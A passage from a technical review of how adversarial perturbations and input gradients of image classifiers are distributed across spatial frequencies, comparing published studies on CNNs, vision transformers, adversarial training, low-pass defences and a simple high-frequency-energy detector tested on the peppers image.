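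### Small filters and the uncertainty principle

Pooling and strides can't be the only cause. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that small filters push a network towards fine detail during training. It starts from the premise that a large network can fit its training images in countless ways, and that its design affects which solution training finds. Researchers call this effect implicit bias. Earlier theory had shown that linear networks with filters as wide as the image favour solutions built from few frequencies, while linear fully connected networks, in which every value feeds into every value of the next layer, favour small weights overall.

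A small filter can't single out a few frequencies because, by the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern that covers few pixels must spread over many frequencies. A filter with one non-zero weight contains all frequencies equally. In a row of 32 pixels, a filter that averages two neighbours passes a share cos²(πk/32) of the power at k cycles per row, which is 99% at one cycle and 50% at eight. A filter 32 pixels wide can be a single wave that responds to only one frequency.

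Ortega Caro and colleagues state a theorem about linear convolutional networks, whose layers combine into one list of weights per class. The Fourier transform of the combined filters is the product of their individual transforms, and according to the theorem, confining each filter to fewer pixels moves the energy of this product towards high frequencies. The outline of the proof is not convincing by itself, because it gives an upper limit on the size of the product, which can't show where the energy lies. Stacking small filters can also make a network smoother. For example, two averaging filters in a row pass only 25% of the power at eight cycles. The uncertainty principle allows small filters to respond to fine detail, but whether they do depends on the weights learned in training.

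The experiments are stronger. On CIFAR-10, they compared four designs:

- **Fully connected:** every value has its own weight for every value in the next layer.
- **Full-width convolution:** the filters are as wide as the image.
- **Locally connected:** the filters are small, but each position has its own weights.
- **Small-filter convolution:** the filters are small and every position uses the same weights, as in ordinary networks.

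PGD perturbations of the small-filter networks had much more high-frequency energy than those of the full-width networks, and adding layers increased it. Perturbations of the locally connected networks had less, particularly for the deeper networks. The high-frequency energy therefore depended on reusing the same weights across the image as well as on small filters. In a separate series with filter widths from 3 to 32 pixels, narrower filters produced weights with a larger share of high-frequency energy.

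The spectra of the perturbations matched those of the gradients only loosely, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.50. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only some of the features a network has learned. Taking the sign of the gradient also changes the spectrum.

To test more directly what networks learn, the researchers added a faint pattern to the training and test images. Each class had its own pattern, confined to one ring of frequencies. A network that learns this cue can classify almost perfectly, while one that misses it stays near the 35–41% accuracy that these linear networks reach on ordinary CIFAR-10.

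| Linear network | High-frequency cue, one hidden layer | High-frequency cue, three hidden layers | Medium-frequency cue, three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters | 53.60% | 98.47% | 94.17% |
| Full-width filters | 41.38% | 40.97% | 39.80% |
| Fully connected | 41.38% | 41.21% | 46.37% |
| Locally connected | 46.23% | 54.73% | 47.36% |

All the networks in the table reached at least 99.78% with a low-frequency cue, although that cue was also the strongest. The networks can all represent the same functions, because each linear design can produce any set of pixel weights. The full-width network could therefore have used the high-frequency cue, but it didn't learn to do so in training.

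The table covers only linear networks. For nonlinear ones, the group scattered the cue over about a fifth of the frequencies, chosen at random. Small-filter networks reached 98.8%, full-width networks 79.5% and fully connected networks 59.6%. This supports the idea that nonlinear networks are also biased towards using a few informative frequencies, but it doesn't isolate high frequencies.

### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

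A vision transformer, or ViT, has almost no convolutions. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers using the same weights for every patch, and then combines information from all the patches. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained ViTs with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and stopped training a ResNet18 early so that its accuracy was similar, at about 80%. PGD perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies for all three ViTs than for the ResNet18. Smaller patches gave higher frequencies, and giving each patch position its own weights lowered the frequencies further. The transformers were still vulnerable to PGD, which succeeded on between 99.7% and 100% of the images for each one.

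Later measurements at ImageNet scale agree on the direction. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports a high-frequency ratio of 0.55 for the input gradients of ResNet50 and 0.37 for ViT-B/16, a common transformer with 16-pixel-wide patches. The ratio compares average log magnitudes in the upper half of the frequency range with the total, so a flat spectrum scores about 0.5. Because the logarithm compresses large differences, these figures are not shares of energy. *Season* (2026) compares energies and finds 1.75 times as much at high frequencies as at low ones for ResNet50, against 0.88 times for ViT-B/16. Definitions of "high" differ, so the twofold gap between the models is more informative than either number.

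Transformers also have a repeating pattern in their gradients. They cut an image into patches and apply the same weights to each, which is a convolution whose stride equals its width, as in the 2 × 2 example, but with a width of 16 pixels instead of 2. In a 224-pixel image, a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels has energy only at multiples of 14 cycles per image, while one that repeats every two pixels can have energy only at zero and the maximum of 112. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) added up gradients over many images and found the same pattern in every patch, with more sensitivity at the centre than at the edges. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also found patch grids in gradient-based heat maps, as did *DAVE* (2026) across several families of transformer. For Swin, a transformer that works within local windows, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes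 a finer texture aligned with the windows, but only as a visual impression.

The frequencies that fool a network needn't be those with the most energy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested this by removing the high frequencies from attacked CIFAR-10 images and then gradually restoring them. With only the lowest frequencies present, convolutional networks did equally well on attacked and clean images. As higher frequencies were restored, their accuracy on attacked images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. For transformers, a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between clean and attacked images appeared at low and medium frequencies. The attacks therefore fooled convolutional networks mainly through medium and high frequencies, while attacks on transformers also used lower ones.

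These results seem to conflict with Muzellec and colleagues' description of the gradient's high frequencies as uninformative noise. They base this description on evidence that a smoothed gradient predicts changes in the network's output almost as well as the full one. But an attack chooses its pixel changes to exploit the gradient, so high-frequency details that matter little for most pixel changes can matter a great deal for an attack.

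Evidence on modern convolutional networks is thinner. Muzellec and colleagues report that results for ConvNeXt, a 2022 design, are consistent with those for ResNet50, and that smoothing the gradient improved its heat maps more than a ViT's. ConvNeXt has no max-pooling, but it shrinks its grids with 2 × 2 filters at stride 2, as in Herdt and colleagues' example. RepLKNet instead uses filters up to 31 positions wide. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024), added high-frequency noise harmed ResNet most and low-frequency noise harmed ViT, while RepLKNet withstood both. Replacing its large filters with 3 × 3 ones made it less robust on several measures. This fits the argument about small filters, although sensitivity to added noise is only indirect evidence about gradients.

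### The backward path and what the network learns

The rough gradients in Muzellec and colleagues' untrained ResNet50 must come from its layers and random weights, since the network has learned nothing. In the planted-cue experiment, the networks could all represent the same functions but differed in what they learned. Both architecture and training can therefore make gradients rough, but none of these experiments measures how much each contributes in an ordinary trained classifier.

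Herdt and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can lose some of this roughness and still classify almost as accurately. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with a bilinear downsampling step between two stride-1 convolutions, and trained the replacements to reproduce the original outputs. In ResNet50, this made the gradients at the inner layers smoother, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%.

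*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) gives a theorem for data in which neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as in photographs, linking the high-frequency part of the gradient's spectrum to how abruptly the trained network's output changes with its input. A network that has learned a more jagged function should then have a rougher gradient, whatever layers it uses.

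The training data also affect the perturbations' frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues found the same differences between network designs on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but none on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail. If small filters produced high-frequency perturbations regardless of the data, the MNIST networks would have differed too. Adversarial training also shifts perturbations toward lower frequencies without changing the network's layers.

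In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained ImageNet classifiers to match recordings from the human visual cortex as well as to label pictures. In all their networks, with or without this guidance, the power of PGD perturbations rose towards high frequencies. Part of that rise comes from summing the power in rings around frequency zero, since the outer rings contain more coefficients, but this doesn't affect the comparison between networks. Every guided network put a smaller share of the power into the highest octave, 56 to 112 cycles per image, than the unguided one did. The pattern was much the same for FGSM and for an ℓ2 version of PGD, which suggests that the sign step is not the main source of the high frequencies here.

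The guided networks were also harder to fool, so Shao and colleagues tested whether the shift towards low frequencies was the reason. They trained other networks on images with the fine detail scrambled. This pushed the networks much further towards low frequencies than the brain recordings had, but made them only modestly more robust.

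## PGD perturbations measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A finished PGD perturbation can have a different spectrum from the input gradient. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image, subtracted the original from the attacked image to get the perturbation, and took its Fourier transform. They then averaged the magnitude of each coefficient over the images that the network misclassified.

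The perturbations for a standard network had nearly the same average strength at every frequency, as independent random noise would. When the network was adversarially trained, they were strongest at low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

The paper does not give the attack's norm or budget. If the attack was ℓ∞, the sign step contributed to the flat spectrum, and if it was ℓ2, the gradient's spectrum was already flat. Yin and colleagues warned that such statistics depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. They presented their measurements as a check on a common belief about adversarial noise, not as a way to detect attacks.

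### Fourier heat maps

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to its images. For each frequency (i, j), they took a wave U with an ℓ2 norm of 1, whose transform is zero everywhere except at (i, j) and the mirror-image coefficient. The test image is

X + r · v · U

where v sets the strength of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. In colour images, each channel gets its own random sign. The network's error rate over many such images becomes the colour of one point in the plot, and repeating the test for every frequency fills in a "Fourier heat map".

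On CIFAR-10, with v = 4 and 1,000 test images, a standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on adversarial examples or on images with Gaussian noise were much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. A second test used random noise confined to a band of frequencies. The standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the band covered only the 3 × 3 lowest coefficients, but it did far worse than them at high frequencies.

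These waves have a norm of 4, more than twice the maximum of 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. They also do not depend on the image's content, whereas an attacker combines many frequencies and chooses the phase of each. A heat map therefore shows which frequencies a network is fragile to on average, and a frequency that looks safe on it may still be useful to an attacker.

### JPEG and low-pass filters

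Several groups proposed JPEG compression as a defence against adversarial noise. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block to cosine frequencies and rounds the coefficients, usually most coarsely at high frequencies. This would remove most of the noise if it had only high frequencies. Yin and colleagues used the heat maps to explain why the defence failed. A standard network is fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who can no longer use the high ones will easily find errors at lower ones.

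The attacker doesn't need to choose the new frequencies by hand. Suppose the defender puts a low-pass filter P in front of a classifier with loss L. The loss becomes L(Px), and by the chain rule its gradient with respect to the image x is P∇L(Px), because the matrix of such a filter is symmetric. This gradient contains only frequencies that the filter lets through. Taking signs adds some high-frequency content, which the filter removes, but the rest reaches the classifier. JPEG is harder to differentiate because a rounded coefficient doesn't change when the image changes very slightly, but an attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation.

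In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network that relies on low frequencies is robust. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images, keeping only the central 16 × 16 frequency coefficients of each image, and compared it with a standard network and an adversarially trained one. They attacked the networks with 20-step ℓ∞ PGD, using a step size of 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

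| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on clean images | On clean images after the low-pass filter | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.43% | 46.71% | 0% |
| Trained on low-pass images | 92.03% | 91.45% | 0.05% |
| Adversarially trained | 81.98% | 78.63% | 51.69% |

Filtering the input of an unmodified network halves its accuracy even without an attack. Retraining on filtered images restores the accuracy, but the retrained network has almost no resistance to PGD. Huang and colleagues found that the PGD perturbations against this network were concentrated in the central part of the spectrum, and that the attack depended on their low-frequency part. A filter at the input would therefore not have protected the network.

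In Yin and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression also reduced a standard network's accuracy, from 96.3% on clean images to an average of 80.1% over five compression strengths. Low-pass filtering helps against some kinds of non-adversarial corruption. A network trained with a low-pass filter at its input correctly classified 89% of images with Gaussian blur, compared with 73% for the standard network, but it did worse than the standard network on fog and low contrast.

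### Lower frequencies on larger photographs

Maiya and colleagues argue that the early success of blurring and JPEG compression helped entrench the idea that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise, and that most of the experiments supporting this idea used CIFAR-10. They repeated the frequency analysis on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version with images 64 pixels wide. They attacked ResNet-18 networks using ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two datasets. They then took the derivative of the network's largest output with respect to the perturbation, applied the cosine transform and averaged the result over the validation images.

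On CIFAR-10, the large spectral values of the perturbations were towards high frequencies for the standard network, and adversarial training shifted them towards low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, they were at low to middle frequencies even for the standard networks, and adversarial training concentrated them further. Maiya and colleagues concluded that the frequency content of PGD attacks depends on the dataset. They found the same trends with VGG-16 networks and with an ℓ2 attack.

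Their maps show which frequencies have more power but not how much more, because they use histogram equalisation. This method reassigns the brightness levels in a picture so that each occurs about equally often. A spectrum that varies by 10% can then show the same contrast as one that varies a thousandfold. The gradient in the CIFAR-10 map may therefore have only slightly more power at high frequencies than at low ones.

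Other experiments in the paper don't depend on the colour scale. Maiya and colleagues numbered the cosine frequencies from 0 to 63 and trained networks on images with some frequencies missing. Dropping 90% of frequencies 0 to 15 lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest frequencies, 48 to 63, made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. They also ran attacks restricted to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks succeeded most often against standard CIFAR-10 networks, while low-frequency attacks succeeded most often against adversarially trained ones. This reversal did not appear on TinyImageNet or ImageNet.

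Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, put the gradient on a numerical scale. They took its Fourier transform and divided the spectrum into rings around frequency zero. The "Fourier sensitivity" at distance k is

Pₖ = (gradient power in ring k) / (total gradient power, excluding frequency zero)

averaged over 1,000 validation images. Standard CIFAR-10 networks had the highest values at high frequencies and standard ImageNet networks in the middle of the range. Networks trained on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, were most sensitive at low frequencies.

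Outer rings contain more coefficients, so the curve rises over most of the range even for a flat spectrum. The high-frequency peak for CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect only a flat gradient spectrum. But for ImageNet, the ring at 112 cycles per image has about three times as many coefficients as the ring at 37. If it still has less total power, its average power per coefficient must be less than a third as large. That supports Maiya and colleagues' finding that ImageNet gradients are weaker at high frequencies.

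### Dataset or image size?

The highest frequency along one axis of a CIFAR-10 image, 16 cycles per image, is a low frequency in a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph. Perhaps CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks use details of about the same size relative to the object, and these details count as high-frequency in CIFAR-10 and low-frequency in ImageNet only because the resolutions differ.

In filtering experiments by Krishnamachari and colleagues, whether the CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet network depended more on fine detail varied with the scale used to measure frequency. Relative to the full frequency range, the CIFAR-10 network depended more on it. Removing everything beyond roughly a third of the range, or 5 cycles per image, cut a standard ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 18.6%. On a set of 25 ImageNet classes, a cutoff at the same fraction, or 37 cycles, cut accuracy only from 84.6% to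 77.2%. In cycles per image, the ImageNet network depended more on fine detail, since its accuracy fell to 54.2% with a cutoff at 20 cycles, while the CIFAR-10 network still reached 78.1% with a cutoff at 11.

Image size can't be the whole explanation, though. Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, trained new networks on them and reported that these behaved much like the networks trained at the original sizes. If resolution alone mattered, the gradients should have moved towards the top of the smaller frequency range. SVHN images are also 32 pixels wide, like those of CIFAR-10, but networks trained on them are most sensitive at low frequencies. A plausible reason is that broad strokes are enough to identify a digit, whereas fur or feathers can help to tell CIFAR-10's animals apart.

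### Do the 2019 and 2021 results conflict?

On CIFAR-10, Maiya and colleagues found gradients that lean towards high frequencies, and Yin and colleagues found perturbations with a flat spectrum. These findings agree well because taking signs weakens both positive and negative correlations between pixels, which flattens the spectrum of a gradient that leans towards either high or low frequencies.

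For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues published heat maps but no averaged spectrum of PGD perturbations. In one map, made with waves of norm 40, the standard network's error rate was at least 95% over a large area around frequency zero. Low-frequency waves were therefore very damaging, which agrees with the later paper.

The papers also use "high-frequency" in different senses. Yin and colleagues compare a perturbation with natural images, while Maiya and colleagues look for the part of the frequency range where its values are largest. In an idealised 224-pixel photograph, with power proportional to 1/f², the power per coefficient falls by a factor of about 12,500 between 1 and 112 cycles per image. Suppose a perturbation's power falls by a factor of only 100 over the same range. Its largest values are at low frequencies, so it is low-frequency in Maiya and colleagues' sense. But relative to the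 photograph, it is about 125 times stronger at the top of the range than at the bottom, which makes it high-frequency in Yin and colleagues' sense.

Researchers still disagree about whether a gradient's spectrum can be used in place of the perturbation's. Citing the chain rule, Maiya and colleagues state that the cosine transform of the gradient is proportional to that of the perturbation. This is true of a single ℓ2 step but not of a signed step, as the leakage they noticed in their own ℓ∞ attack shows. Their ℓ2 experiment doesn't test whether the two are proportional, because it measures the gradient again rather than the finished perturbation.

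The arcsine law gives a rough estimate of the error. A Gaussian gradient with the same 1/f² spectrum as the idealised 32-pixel photograph has 21% of its energy outside the central low-frequency square. After taking signs, 64% of the energy keeps that distribution. If the other 36% were spread evenly over all frequencies, which overstates the effect, the share outside the square would rise to about 41%. So even a gradient as smooth as a photograph could produce a perturbation with up to twice the photograph's share of high frequencies, still well short of the 75% for white noise.

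Shao and colleagues measured ℓ∞ PGD perturbations using a ResNet-18, 50 ImageNet classes and a budget of 4/255, and found a rise towards high frequencies. Whether this contradicts the gradient maps depends on how they calculated the power in each frequency ring, which they describe as a sum in their results section but an average in their methods section. A rising sum is compatible with a flat or gently falling spectrum. A rising average would mean that the perturbations had more power per coefficient at high frequencies, and that the gradient maps are a poor guide to them. Their published comparison with ℓ2 PGD shows only how each network differs from a baseline, so we can't tell from it how much the sign step adds to the high frequencies overall.

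### Perturbations follow the network's sensitivity

Krishnamachari and colleagues tested whether changing which frequencies a network is sensitive to would also change the frequencies of attacks against it. During training, they penalized gradient power outside a chosen frequency band. When they chose middle frequencies, PGD perturbations against the network were concentrated there too. On CIFAR-10, this network classified 90.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the standard network. They concluded that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the network under attack and are not inherently high or low.

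Their attack was ℓ2 PGD, which builds its perturbation from scaled gradients, so a close match with the gradient's spectrum is almost guaranteed. Huang and colleagues tested a less certain case, ℓ∞ PGD, which takes the sign of the gradient at each step. They averaged the spectra of 2,000 perturbations for each network. For the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks trained on low-pass images, the average spectrum showed a clear square in the same central region as the training filter, so the networks' bias toward low frequencies was still visible after the sign step.

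They then separated each perturbation into frequency bands to find out which lowered accuracy most. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part lowered a standard network's accuracy more than a low-frequency part with the same number of coefficients. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the low-frequency part lowered it more. Krishnamachari and colleagues instead found CIFAR-100 networks most sensitive at high frequencies, as on CIFAR-10. Their ring totals favour high frequencies, which may explain some of the difference.

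Huang and colleagues interpret this as attacks targeting the frequencies that a network relies on, but their own results suggest a more complicated relation. Keeping only the central 32 × 32 of the 64 × 64 coefficients cut a standard Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy on clean images from 60.48% to 18.42%. That is a proportionally larger loss than on CIFAR-10, yet the Tiny ImageNet attacks did most of their damage at low frequencies. A network can need fine detail to classify an image correctly and still be easiest to fool with coarser changes.

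### What adversarial training changes

All of these groups found that adversarial training moves perturbations or gradients towards low frequencies on every dataset they tested. Maiya and colleagues dispute only that perturbations are always high-frequency before adversarial training. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily because natural images have so little energy there. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the table loses only about three percentage points of accuracy when the filter removes the high frequencies. The equivalent Tiny ImageNet network falls from 46.64% to 32.18%, so it still relies considerably on them.

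In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy on images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, from 54% to 69%. But it lowered accuracy on foggy images, where the change is mostly low-frequency, from 90% to 73%.

Yin and colleagues trained a network on random low-frequency noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the foggiest images was 46%, compared with 74% for the standard network. Maiya and colleagues interpreted this as a claim that low-frequency training gives no protection at low frequencies, and reported that adversarial training at a single low frequency does protect against attacks at that frequency. The two findings are compatible because matching fog's average spectrum reproduces the strength of each wave but not how the waves combine in a real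 foggy image.

Low-frequency sensitivity doesn't by itself make a network robust, as the network trained on low-pass images shows. To compare how networks use low frequencies, Huang and colleagues kept only the central 8 × 8 coefficients of each image. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 57.82% of these images correctly, compared with 45.29% for the network trained on low-pass images and 17.93% for the standard one. Huang and colleagues believe that adversarial training teaches a network to use shapes, which survive this blurring, more than textures.

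### Brain-guided networks and frequency bands

Shao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in May 2026. They guided each network with recordings from one of seven successive areas of the human visual system, and the later areas gave more protection against attacks. Control networks learned to match either random signals or recordings for other images.

Shao and colleagues tested whether the gain in robustness could be explained by a shift towards the lowest frequencies or towards the "human channel", the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image in which added noise most disrupts human object recognition. They divided the spectrum into six bands and compared each network's share of perturbation power in each band with that of an unguided baseline. Across ten guided and control networks, they report four significant rank correlations between the change in a band's share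 and the gain in robustness. The middle column below gives each band's share in a flat spectrum, counting frequencies up to 112 cycles per image.

| Cycles per image | Share of a flat spectrum | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.1% | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | 1.2% | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 18.8% | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | 75% | −0.81 |

The negative correlation at 7–14 cycles means that robustness doesn't simply improve as power moves to lower frequencies. But the four correlations are not independent evidence, because the shares add up to 100%, so a network with a smaller share in the top band must have a larger share in at least one other band.

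To test for cause and effect, Shao and colleagues trained new networks on images in which they had scrambled the phases of frequencies outside a chosen band. Scrambling keeps the power at each frequency but destroys the structure, so a network learns not to rely on those frequencies. They scrambled 30% of the training images in a weak version and 50% in a strong one. They then confirmed from the perturbation spectra that the networks relied less on frequencies outside the band.

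Steering networks towards the human channel made them less robust than the baseline, and stronger steering reduced robustness more. Steering them towards both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness, while steering towards low frequencies alone improved it slightly or not at all. In the reverse experiment, scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. The human channel was therefore not sufficient for robustness despite its near-perfect correlation, and the lower frequencies mattered more.

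A further comparison used frequency-steered networks whose training procedure was closer to that of the guided networks. One shifted towards low frequencies about twice as far as the guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. Another shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area, whose own shift was minimal. The frequency-steered networks also became little or no more similar to the brain recordings. Shao and colleagues suspect that the guided networks are robust because of how they organise categories internally, and that the change in their perturbation spectra is a side effect.

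## The peppers image and a one-number detector

Someone who screens incoming images doesn't have the clean originals to subtract, so a detector has to pick out the noise while the photograph is still there. Corbino proposed doing this in July 2026 with a single number:

T = (difference energy of the image) / (energy of the image)

For an image, the difference energy includes differences between both horizontal and vertical neighbours. Most photographs have a small T, and FGSM raises it by adding differences between neighbouring pixels throughout the image, so the detector flags images with a high T. It needs no training, attack examples or access to the classifier, and its computing time grows linearly with the number of pixels.

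Multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves T unchanged. Adding the same amount to every pixel lowers T, because the differences stay the same while the denominator grows. T therefore depends on brightness and contrast as well as fine detail.

### Why T measures frequency

In the simplest version, we subtract each pixel from the next one. Shifting a picture by one pixel multiplies its Fourier coefficient F(k, l) by e^(iω₁), where ω₁ = 2πk/N is the angle through which the wave advances per pixel. The differences in that direction therefore have the transform (e^(iω₁) − 1) · F(k, l), and

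|e^(iω₁) − 1|² = 2 − 2 cos ω₁ = 4 sin²(ω₁/2)

The other direction gives the same expression with ω₂ = 2πl/N. Parseval's theorem turns both sums over pixels into sums over frequencies, and the fixed factor cancels:

T = Σ |F(k, l)|² · [4 sin²(ω₁/2) + 4 sin²(ω₂/2)] / Σ |F(k, l)|²

(This treats opposite edges of the picture as neighbours, which adds only one pair of pixels to each row and column.)

So T is the average of the bracket over all frequencies, weighted by the image's power. The bracket is 0 for a constant image and about 0.006 for a wave with two cycles along each side of a 227×227 image. It is 0.59 for stripes that repeat every eight pixels, 4 for stripes that alternate every pixel, and 8 for a one-pixel checkerboard. If the spectrum is flat, each sin² averages one half, so T is 4.

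Corbino computes the differences with "mimetic" operators from an open-source library called MOLE. These are finite-difference formulas that satisfy a discrete version of Gauss's divergence theorem. They are equally accurate at the border and in the interior, so the frame of the picture does not raise T artificially. They come in orders 2, 4, 6 and 8. Away from the border, order 2 is the simple difference between neighbours, and order 4 combines four pixels in a row:

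(x₁ − 27x₂ + 27x₃ − x₄) / 24

For slow waves, the two formulas give nearly the same answer. For pixels that alternate between +1 and −1, the simple difference has a size of 2 and the four-pixel formula 2.33, so the square rises from 4 to 5.4. Higher orders therefore give more weight to the highest frequencies. Flat noise has a T of about 5.1 at order 4 and 5.75 at order 8.

### Bell pepper, doormat, maraca

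Corbino tested the detector on the peppers photograph that comes with MATLAB's image-processing software, resized to 227 × 227 pixels. The classifier, a compact ImageNet network called SqueezeNet, labelled the clean image "bell pepper" with a confidence of 0.41. With a budget of 16/255, FGSM changed the label to "doormat". PGD with 20 steps changed it to "maraca" with a confidence close to 1. Both attacks altered the colour image. The detector then converted the result to greyscale and computed T.

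| Order | T, clean | T, FGSM | T, PGD | FGSM ÷ clean | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0229 | 0.0937 | 0.0445 | 4.09 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.0252 | 0.114 | 0.0524 | 4.54 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 0.0263 | 0.133 | 0.0587 | 5.05 | 2.23 |

Order 6 falls between the last two rows, with ratios of 4.76 and 2.15. PGD is the stronger attack but raises T less because many of its pixel values do not reach the limit.

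As a control, Corbino added a smooth wave that also peaked at ε, with two cycles along each side of the picture. T stayed within 1% of its clean value. However, the wave has less energy than the FGSM perturbation because most of its pixels are well below the peak. The squared sines average one half in each direction, so the wave has a quarter of the energy of a full sign pattern and half the ℓ2 norm.

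The mismatch makes little difference to the result, though. The wave's T is 0.006, lower than the photograph's 0.023, so adding more of the wave lowers the average. Doubling the wave's amplitude to match the ℓ2 norm of a sign pattern would lower T by perhaps 1 to 3%, if the wave is uncorrelated with the photograph.

A more informative control would have been random noise of +ε or −ε at each pixel. It would almost certainly have raised T about as much as FGSM, even though it isn't an attack, because T contains no information about the direction of the input gradient. Camera noise also raises T. By the estimates below, greyscale noise with a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 9 levels out of 255, which can occur in a photograph taken in poor light, would raise the T of the peppers image as much as PGD did.

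### Checking the figures by hand

Suppose the perturbation has a flat spectrum, is uncorrelated with the image and adds a fraction r to the image's energy. An image with energy E has difference energy TE. The noise has energy rE and difference energy 4rE. Without correlation the energies simply add, so the attacked image has

T′ = (T + 4r) / (1 + r)

Solving for r gives r = (T′ − T)/(4 − T′). With the order-2 values, r is 0.0708/3.906, or 1.8%, for FGSM and 0.0216/3.956, or about 0.5%, for PGD. FGSM quadrupled T with less than 2% extra energy because the noise has a T of 4, about 175 times the photograph's.

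A full sign pattern has an energy of ε² per pixel value, which is 0.0039 for ε = 16/255. To compare this with 1.8%, we have to allow for the greyscale conversion, which usually gives red, green and blue the weights 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. If the three channels always change in the same direction, the grey value changes by the full ε. If their signs are independent, the changes partly cancel and only 45% of the energy remains. To produce the 1.8%, the photograph's root-mean-square grey value would have to be 0.47 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. Both are ordinary values for a photograph, so the reported T is consistent with a nearly full sign pattern.

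The higher orders test the assumption that the noise has a flat spectrum. Replacing the 4 in the formula with 5.07 for order 4 and 5.75 for order 8 gives an r for FGSM of 1.8% and 1.9%, respectively. For PGD, orders 2, 4 and 8 give 0.55%, 0.54% and 0.57%. If the noise had consisted mainly of waves four pixels long, the order-8 estimate would have been about 14% lower than the order-2 estimate. The small rise at order 8 may come from noise with slightly more energy at high frequencies, or from the different formulas used near the border.

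This check can't detect slow variation in the noise, which adds energy but almost no difference energy. PGD's r is only 30% of FGSM's, about what random gradient signs would produce, but real gradient signs are more consistent than random ones. So the PGD noise probably had more energy than the formula suggests, either as slow variation or as colour-channel changes that cancelled in greyscale.

If the noise is independent of the image, its chance overlap with the photograph's edges would typically change the FGSM score by no more than about 0.0005 at this image size. But an attack depends on the image, and a pattern that systematically sharpened or softened existing edges would shift T further in one direction.

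Much of the research on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 uses budgets of 8/255 or 4/255, smaller than the 16/255 that Corbino calls a standard choice. Halving ε divides the noise energy by four. If the pattern stayed the same, then by the formula, FGSM at 8/255 would multiply the order-2 score by 1.8 instead of 4.1, and PGD would multiply it by 1.2 instead of 1.9. At 4/255, even FGSM would multiply it by only 1.2.

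### Clean photographs differ as much as attacks do

A fourfold rise in one photograph's T is useful for detection only if other clean photographs don't score that high. The test covers only one photograph and one network. Attacks on transformers, whose gradients tend to be smoother than those of convolutional networks, might well add less high-frequency energy.

How much T varies among clean images depends largely on how much their spectra differ in steepness. If power falls with frequency f as 1/f^α, the exponent α is the spectral slope, and a larger α means a smoother image. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) describes the exponent as varying only slightly among natural images. Van der Schaaf (1998), in *Natural image statistics and visual processing*, found instead that both the total power and its fall with frequency vary considerably from image to image.

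The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a small variation. In *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001) measured an average slope of 1.88 on 133 outdoor photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.42. They cite nearly the same figures for the full database of about 4,000 images from which these were taken. On a logarithmic plot that covers many powers of ten, slopes of 1.5 and 2.3 both look like steadily falling lines. But T depends heavily on the weak, high-frequency end of the spectrum, where the two lines are far apart.

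The slope also depends on the subject of the photograph. In *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010) compared several collections and found average slopes of 2.03 for natural scenes, 2.75 for household objects, 2.90 for plants and 3.54 for faces. The standard deviation within the natural scenes was 0.33. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a range for natural scenes equivalent to power slopes of 1.6 to 3.0, with a peak at 2.4.

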